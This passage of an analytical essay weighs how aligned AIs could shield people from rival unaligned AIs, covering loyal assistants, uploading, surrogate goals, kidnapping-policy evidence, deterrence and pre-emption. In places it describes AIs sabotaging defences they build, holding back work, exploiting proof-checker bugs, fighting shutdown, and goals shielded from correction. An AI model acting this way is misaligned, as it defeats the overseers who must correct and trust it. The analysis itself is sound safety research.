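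Buterin would rather keep people connected and give each of them an AI on their own device that is loyal only to them, so that anyone facing a superhuman persuader has the help of "a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". A Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours is a very modest existing version. He also wants people to get their information from many separate places, so that no single system can shape what everybody believes. Getting this to everyone quickly would be hard, so he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and others whose decisions matter most.

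Kokotajlo asks who would supply the loyal AI. In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and the only company near the leader has a misaligned AI of its own. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asks why, if defensive AI reliably kept ahead, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

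A loyal assistant also gains great power over the person it serves, because it decides which messages to treat as manipulation. If it makes mistakes, that person may never see the argument that would have revealed them.

A less burdensome compromise is to limit what a manipulated person can do. Suppose that, in the earlier example of twelve trustees, a change to the AI's long-term aims takes effect only if seven of them still support it a year later. A persuader then has to keep seven people convinced for a year, while the trustees can go on seeing friends and reading the news. But correcting a mistake in those aims would also take a year, so an order to stop the AI should take effect immediately. An attacker could still use that order to remove the AI from the conflict, which is less bad than gaining control of it.

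### Storing people, copying minds and recording values

Putting people into storage for later revival would remove most of the burden of defending them. They would need no food supply, workplaces or clean cities, and guards could protect them in fewer places. Few people would welcome this, as Christiano acknowledges. Nobody can yet freeze and revive a person, so the resources required are unknown.

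If revival works, storing people protects them as beneficiaries, but it postpones their role as a source of instructions, because a stored person can't answer a question or notice that an AI has gone wrong. Waking a small group in rotation would help but would leave that group exposed. A storage site would also be an excellent target, because its occupants can't flee and destroying the machinery would kill them all.

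Uploading would mean running a person's mind on a computer. In *AI 2027* this becomes possible by 2029, and Buterin, accepting the scenario for the sake of argument, half-jokingly suggests moving into a robot body with a continuous backup in another brand of robot on Mars. If uploading worked, it would remove much of the asymmetry that Christiano worries about, because a person with many copies would be about as hard to kill as an AI and would not be affected by disease.

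However, the copies would be software, so an attacker could steal one and alter it to give false instructions, or threaten to hurt it indefinitely. People also disagree about whether a copy is the same person as the original. If it isn't, uploading protects the source of instructions but not the original's life. The AIs in *AI 2027* scan the brains of people they have killed and store the copies, which doesn't protect those people. Some people would refuse to upload because they doubt that a copy would be them, and an AI that served them would still have to defend their bodies. If 10% of the world refused, a rival could still threaten 800 million people.

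Recording values takes far fewer resources, because an AI can store a description of what its principal wants using almost no resources. A fixed text is hard to get right and hard to correct, so the AI could instead keep a detailed model of the principal and predict what they would have said. Or its goal could refer to what the principal wanted on some past date, which nobody can change by killing them now.

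Christiano thinks that what someone would say after a suitable process of reflection is probably the best available way to capture what they really want. If an AI could predict that well enough, it might not need the person alive to learn what they want. But Christiano warns that the reflection could go wrong. The imagined, more thoughtful version of the person might be selfish, with values opposed to those of the person today, who could object only if they were still alive.

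The record would protect the AI's instructions but not anyone's life, and it could give someone a reason to kill. If a principal changes her mind but hasn't updated the record, anyone who prefers her old opinions would benefit from her death, as an heir might when a rich relative is about to rewrite her will. Frequent updates would reduce this incentive, but each update is another chance to tamper with the record.

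### Defences built by AIs that might sabotage them

Many of these measures depend on AI to design, build or run them, which exposes them to the sabotage Demski described. Building many different AIs may not help much, because Demski expects even hundreds of companies to train on similar data with similar methods, so their AIs could share the same faults.

Davidson, who suggested checking the AI's proposals against those of human experts, adds that an AI caught holding back would risk being trained to stop, which might also remove some of its misalignment. He concedes that a company probably wouldn't make the effort.

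Kokotajlo doubts that the staff would agree on such evidence, and gives OpenAI as a comparison. He argues that a company that really wanted to prevent a dangerous concentration of power would invest in better ways of governing itself, but that OpenAI's failure to do so doesn't prove bad faith, because people disagree about what it should be doing. In the same way, an AI could run many conspicuous defence projects and neglect only the ones that would work.

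Finnveden thinks the comparison understates the employees' power. A company can ignore a few charities, but not the government and nearly all of civil society at once. A company's whole staff would have similar leverage over its AIs. Kokotajlo accepts this for a company whose staff all distrust the AI, but he was imagining one where the leaders trust it and only a few junior employees are suspicious.

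Ruthenis argues that if a superintelligence supplies the tools for verifying its own promises, it could exploit bugs in programs that check mathematical proofs, or predictable mistakes people make when reading the results. This is a serious problem for Buterin's verified software if the same AI writes both the code and the checker.

The objection applies much less to respirators and air filters than to uploading and long-term storage. People already know how to make respirators and filters, can test them with particle counters that predate advanced AI, and could stockpile them now. Snyder-Beattie prefers simple equipment because it can reach huge numbers of people quickly. Such equipment also leaves little for an AI to sabotage. With uploading or long-term storage, people would have to trust an AI with technology they didn't understand, and the victims of a subtle fault couldn't report it.

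An unaligned AI could also sabotage protective measures before anyone builds them. Viliam suggests that a patient AI would make preparing for disaster look ridiculous, keep people distracted, and identify those who prepared anyway. If it succeeded, most filters would still be in storage, so their quality would hardly matter.

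## Refusing, deterring and pre-empting threats

Respirators, clean rooms and shelters reduce the harm a rival can do. Other measures reduce what a rival gains by threatening people, and they usually require little construction. An aligned AI could refuse every demand, divert threats towards something harmless, or promise to punish whoever makes them. It could also try to disable rivals before they take hostages. Most of these strategies work only if the rival finds them credible, and adopting some makes others less credible.

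### Why refusal should work, and why it is hard to keep up

Suppose a rival gains *G* if the aligned side gives in to a threat and loses *C* if it refuses, perhaps because carrying out the threat uses up weapons or reveals where they are. If the aligned side gives in with probability *p*, threatening pays on average when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If a threatener gains four times as much from a concession as it loses from a failed threat, threats benefit it only when the target gives in more than 20% of the time, so an occasional lapse does little harm. If it gains 49 times as much, the threshold is 2%. A policy of refusal therefore has to be most reliable when the threatener has the most to gain.

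A policy of refusing to give in to threats is hardest to keep once a rival has, for example, taken a town hostage. The policy has already failed to deter the rival, and the AI must now either give in or risk the deaths of the people in the town. An AI that cares about them would rather hand over a power station. The rival knows this, so it has reason to doubt the policy from the start. The AI could perhaps bind itself in advance, but if its principals can correct it, they can also order it to give in, and the rival can threaten them or their children.

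In the earlier bargaining example, a 10% chance that the rival would destroy everything reduced the aligned side's share from 99% to about 94%. An aligned side that never bargains keeps 99% if the rival doesn't attack and loses everything if it does, so it does better than 94% on average only if the chance of an attack falls below about 5%. Refusal therefore has to at least halve the risk, and has to reduce it further if people would gladly give up a few percentage points to avoid a catastrophe.

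### What happened when governments refused to pay kidnappers

Kidnapping is an imperfect analogy, but governments have tried different policies on it for decades. The United States has officially refused concessions to terrorists since March 1973, when kidnappers in Khartoum demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told reporters that the government would not give in to blackmail. Hours after hearing this on the news, the kidnappers murdered two American diplomats and a Belgian official.

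Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, present statistical evidence for refusing. They compared the United States and Britain, which say they never pay, with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries that reportedly pay. They modelled kidnappings as rare events and estimated when their average rate changed. Between 2001 and 2013, concessions to kidnappers encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Between 1978 and 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

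Even the countries that generally refused kidnappers' demands sometimes gave in. Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans, compared with 23.8% of cases involving citizens of the ten countries that reportedly pay. Other governments sometimes made the concessions on behalf of the United States.

The case for deterrence looks weaker in Jenkins (2018), *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a RAND review by a longtime researcher of hostage-taking. Terrorists and other groups kidnapped 356 Americans between 1970 and 2016, about eight a year. They took 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and at least 118 in the 1990s, with no obvious drop after 1973. Jenkins says that these numbers are too small to support confident conclusions, and that nobody can observe how many Americans kidnappers would have taken under another policy.

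Early cases give mixed evidence on whether refusing kidnappers' demands deters kidnapping. In 1969, Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. Kidnappers then took other diplomats, and Brazil released 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused such demands. When Argentina's government took a hard line, guerrillas demanded ransoms from companies instead, and these rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

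New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers at least 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001, including those held by pirates and militants. It finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped. But jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union (excluding Britain), compared with 33% of their British hostages and 25% of their American ones.

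These findings don't necessarily conflict. Ransoms might encourage kidnappers to take more foreigners of every nationality, especially if they often don't know a victim's nationality when they take them. Total kidnappings would then rise without citizens of the countries that pay being taken at a noticeably higher rate. This would be a problem for a policy of refusal among many aligned AIs, because each one that gave in would increase the danger to people the others serve.

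Refusal could also lead to more deaths than it prevents. The American and European figures suggest that captors fail to free 75% of hostages when governments refuse concessions and 19% when they make them. At those rates, refusal would leave fewer people dead or in captivity only if concessions made kidnapping more than about four times as common. Brandt and colleagues find that concessions less than double it. This comparison probably overstates the harm done by refusal, since jihadists' hostility towards the United States also helps explain the American deaths. It also leaves out what kidnappers do with the money, and a rival AI that gained factories through threats could become far more dangerous than a kidnapper with a ransom.

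Jenkins gives several reasons why refusing concessions might fail to deter kidnappers. They may not know about the policy or may not believe it. In the 1980s, for example, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages in Lebanon released, despite its no-concessions policy. Kidnappers may also want things that don't depend on a concession, such as publicity or revenge.

An unaligned AI would probably know the policy and have little use for publicity or revenge, so refusal might deter it better than it deters terrorists. But it might still take hostages as a shield. Jenkins notes that holding hostages protected the kidnappers in Lebanon from American retaliation. A rival AI that wants to be left alone would likewise succeed whenever its opponents held back. To prevent this, the aligned side would have to keep monitoring and disabling it while the hostages were in danger,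 which is a much harder promise to keep than refusing to pay.

### Giving the rival something harmless to threaten

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that an AI adopts so that threats aim at it instead of at what its principals care about. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann published the first post about it in 2017, under the title *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. It works like this:

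1. Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob could threaten to kill her unless she pays him.
2. Before he does, Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across.
3. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice takes this as seriously as a death threat, so she is as likely to pay as before.
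4. If she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, the world contains one more platinum sphere and Alice is still alive.

People can't easily change what they care about, but designers might be able to build such a goal into an AI. The goal would prevent only the deaths that follow when bargaining fails, so the AI could still lose resources to extortion.

Baumann chooses a sphere of an odd size because such objects almost never occur naturally, so the goal won't distract Alice when nobody is threatening her. The AI could instead care about the sphere only if someone makes it as a threat, but it would then need a reliable way to recognise threats. Alice should also mind larger spheres more, because otherwise Bob, wanting a bigger threat, might threaten to kill her as well as to make the sphere.

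In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models can follow such a rule. They wrote 101 scenarios from GPT-4 drafts. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens either to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him or to burn the same amount of money. A model with the surrogate goal should give in equally often in both cases.

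Telling the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. A three-step method did much better. One prompt asked whether the text contained a surrogate threat, another translated that into the ordinary threat, and a third asked for a response without mentioning surrogate goals. Training a model on examples worked about as well but had more side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn without anyone making a threat, the trained models changed their decisions by about 9 percentage points, compared with at most 1 to 5 points for the three-step method.

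The tests used old models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, and covered only the target's behavior. They included no threatener who could choose which threat to make, so the results don't show that a rival would switch to the harmless one.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) introduced *safe* Pareto improvements, which have this property regardless of how the players would have behaved without the change. Surrogate goals are a special case.

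*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. In this version, player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never concede voluntarily, because swerving always gives them a higher payoff.

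Before playing, the two players agree to write down "dare" or "swerve", and they bind themselves to act on the results as follows. Player 1's payoff is listed first in each pair.

| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement | What they actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 1 dares, player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays back 3 |
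| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The same, but player 1 pays back 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The same, but player 1 pays back 4 |

Nobody is worse off in any row, and the players have no new reason to be reckless, even though a clash is now less terrible. Each original payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, which halves every gain and loss. In both versions, daring is the better choice only if the chance that the other player dares is below one in six.

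The players don't have to agree on what would have happened without the agreement in the table. A player who was sure of winning 5 could accept it, because it still gives a winner 5. The same player would reject an agreement to toss a coin over who swerves, since each player's expected payoff would be 3.

In a conflict over hostages, "both dare" means the aligned side refuses and the rival carries out its threat. A safe Pareto improvement would make that outcome less deadly without either side having to admit that its position was weak. But the agreement in the table works only if both players bind themselves in advance and have a way to make payments.

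AI systems might manage this by inspecting each other's programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, studies players who submit programs instead of choosing actions. If the programs' default choices would clash, the programs can "renegotiate" and switch to an outcome that is better for both players.

### Objections to surrogate goals

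The rival has to believe that the AI really cares about the sphere, or it will go on threatening people. Credibility is a problem even for an honest AI, because once it has the new goal, it would do better to keep quiet about it and avoid attracting threats. Baumann suggests announcing the change before making it, and hopes that advanced AIs could verify one another's goals by simulation.

An AI's principals also have to accept its surrogate goal. The AI would sometimes hand over a real power station to stop a rival from making a harmless sphere, and its principals would want to intervene because nobody was in danger. If they can, the rival has no reason to take the goal seriously. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly worried that language models might be less inclined to give in once they realised that the threat could not hurt anyone. Designers would therefore have to protect the surrogate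 goal from correction, which is a dangerous exception to make.

The rival must not lose by the change either. If threatening to create the sphere is harder than threatening people, the rival will go back to threatening people, or even punish the AI for changing its goals. If it is easier, the AI becomes a more attractive target for extortion. For example, a rival that had never dared to threaten anyone might now start, because creating a sphere is legal and killing people is not. Baumann wants threats to stay as attractive as they were before the change, but this depends on things like the price of platinum. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive the different threats are to the other.

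If the AI cares equally about both goals, the rival also has no reason to threaten the harmless one instead of people. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the AI slightly less likely to give in when the rival threatens people. That would work against a rival that understood the arrangement, but a rival that didn't would still threaten people, and the AI would be less likely to give in than before.

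Finally, surrogate goals deflect only threats. A rival that kills people to remove an AI's source of instructions, or to force the aligned side to spend heavily on defence, gains nothing by making spheres instead. Surrogate goals might make protective spending less urgent, but people would still need protection against a rival that wanted them dead.

### Making the rival lose something

Retaliation could deprive a rival AI of its machines, its access to chips and electricity, and its share of the future. Since a small rival has little to lose, the punishment would have to be very certain to deter it.

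In the bargaining example, a threat with a 10% chance of execution raised the rival's share from 1% to about 6%. If the aligned side responded to any threat by trying to destroy the rival, and otherwise bargained as before, the attempt would have to succeed at least 83% of the time to make threatening unprofitable. For a rival whose share the same threat would raise from 10% to 14%, a success rate of 29% would be enough. A rival with a secure and fairly large share is therefore much easier to deter, though it could do more damage if deterrence failed.

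Kidnappers seem to respond to the likelihood of being caught and punished. Jenkins concludes that what happens to kidnappers matters more than whether anyone pays them. American families routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, but the police are likely to catch the kidnappers and courts punish them severely, so the crime is less common than where kidnappers run little risk. Violence against terrorist groups is a less reliable deterrent. Brandt and colleagues found that terrorist casualties generally did not curb kidnappings, because religious fundamentalists were dominant among the terrorists. An unaligned AI might be just as hard to deter if it expected other copies of itself to keep pursuing its goal.

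A threat to retaliate also has to remain believable when the rival can respond by killing hostages. In 1970, guerrillas in Uruguay kidnapped an American official, Dan Mitrione. Diplomatic cables published decades later indicate that the United States urged Uruguay to threaten to execute prominent prisoners if he died. The kidnappers killed him ten days after they seized him.

A threat to retaliate and a policy of refusal are both commitments. In the original game of Chicken, a player who visibly commits to daring leaves the other to choose between a payoff of 1 for swerving and −9 for daring, so the other swerves and the first player gets 5. Both players therefore want to commit first, but if both commit before learning what the other has done, they crash.

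A *commitment race* of this kind could be worse between AIs, because a machine might rewrite its own program within moments of seeing the advantage of committing first. An aligned AI that stopped to consult its principals would lose the race. If it didn't stop, it might bind them to a policy of refusal just after its rival had irrevocably committed to killing hostages whenever anyone refused. The kind of renegotiation DiGiovanni and Clifton describe could make such a clash less harmful, but only if both sides' commitments allowed for it.

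### Armouring the sheep or hunting the wolves

All these problems would disappear if the aligned side could find and disable unaligned AIs before they took hostages. Waiting until they have hostages is dangerous. New America reports that 20% of attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists ended in the hostage's death.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues for defences that "armor the sheep" over those that "hunt down all the wolves". He says the second approach is usually thought to require one dominant power that watches everybody. This can't work in a world with several powers, because each would see the others' surveillance and weapons as a threat and build more of its own. A powerful AI could also take over a centralised defence system and use it to attack.

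Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it is possible. But he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour wouldn't be feasible. He would decide case by case, and thinks armour isn't enough against superintelligence. He thinks less powerful AIs might be allowed to be misaligned, but the most powerful must not be.

The comparison with murder supports punishment better than it supports pre-emption. Police mostly look for murderers after a murder, which works because one murder leaves society intact and the prospect of arrest deters other potential murderers. If an AI's first attack could kill millions, people would have to identify the AI before it had done anything wrong.

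False alarms are a serious problem for pre-emption. Suppose ten out of a million AI systems are secretly hostile, and a very good monitoring system catches 90% of hostile systems and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag nine of the hostile systems and about 10,000 harmless ones. Shutting down everything it flagged could disable hospitals and power grids, while checking each case would give the hostile systems time to react.

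Inspecting only the largest systems would help, since Kokotajlo's standard applies to the most powerful AIs, and those need a great deal of hardware. Buterin thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive way to slow risky AI development, and notes that secure chip technology would also help verify it. He worries that armed forces would demand an exemption. Kokotajlo wants international control of advanced AI, in a form no more dominant than the UN Security Council. Another commenter, Noah Weinberger, replies that five countries have a veto on the Council and would block anything that threatened them. Hardware controls would also do little about an AI that had already spread to ordinary computers.

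Pre-emption can harm the people it is meant to protect. Brazil arrested a reported 8,000 people at the time of the Swiss ambassador's kidnapping, and interrogators commonly used torture. In Argentina, the military regime destroyed the guerrilla groups in a campaign that also targeted the rest of its opposition. Kidnappings declined in both countries. Jenkins thinks the destruction of the groups was the main reason, but stresses that he is not endorsing the methods. He adds that European governments ended kidnappings in much the same way while more often staying within the law.

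An AI with the power to search every computer and shut down any other AI would be far more capable than those regimes. If it turned out to be misaligned, no one would be left to stop it. Searching for and shutting down other AIs could also provoke attacks, because in Saklakov's model an AI that expects people to shut it down will fight even when it is unlikely to win.

### Postures that help or hinder one another

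Protecting people from attack makes it easier for the AI to keep refusing threats. If most people in a threatened town would survive an attack, fewer people would die if the AI refused, and the rival has more reason to believe that the AI will refuse. Punishment also helps, because the rival loses more when a threat fails. But as people become harder to hurt, the surrogate goal must become harder to threaten by the same amount, or the aligned side will invite more extortion.

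A surrogate goal works only if the AI sometimes gives in to threats against it, since otherwise a rival gains nothing by switching to those threats. An AI that never gives in therefore has no use for one. Designers could combine surrogate goals with refusal by making the AI refuse more often when a rival threatens people than when it threatens the surrogate goal. The order of adoption may matter. Baumann notes that rivals might punish an AI for committing to refusal, and he suggests introducing the surrogate goal first so that the punishment is directed at that goal.

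Pre-emption conflicts most sharply with retaliation. Retaliation deters a rival that expects to be safe as long as it behaves, and a policy of hunting down every unaligned AI removes that safety. The aligned side could promise to leave small rivals alone if they stayed small, harmed no one and accepted inspections, and to hunt only those that broke these terms. This would give a weak rival a reason to come forward, but the aligned side would have to keep its word even when it could break it. In a long competition, it would also have to ensure that the AIs it tolerated did not grow faster than it did.
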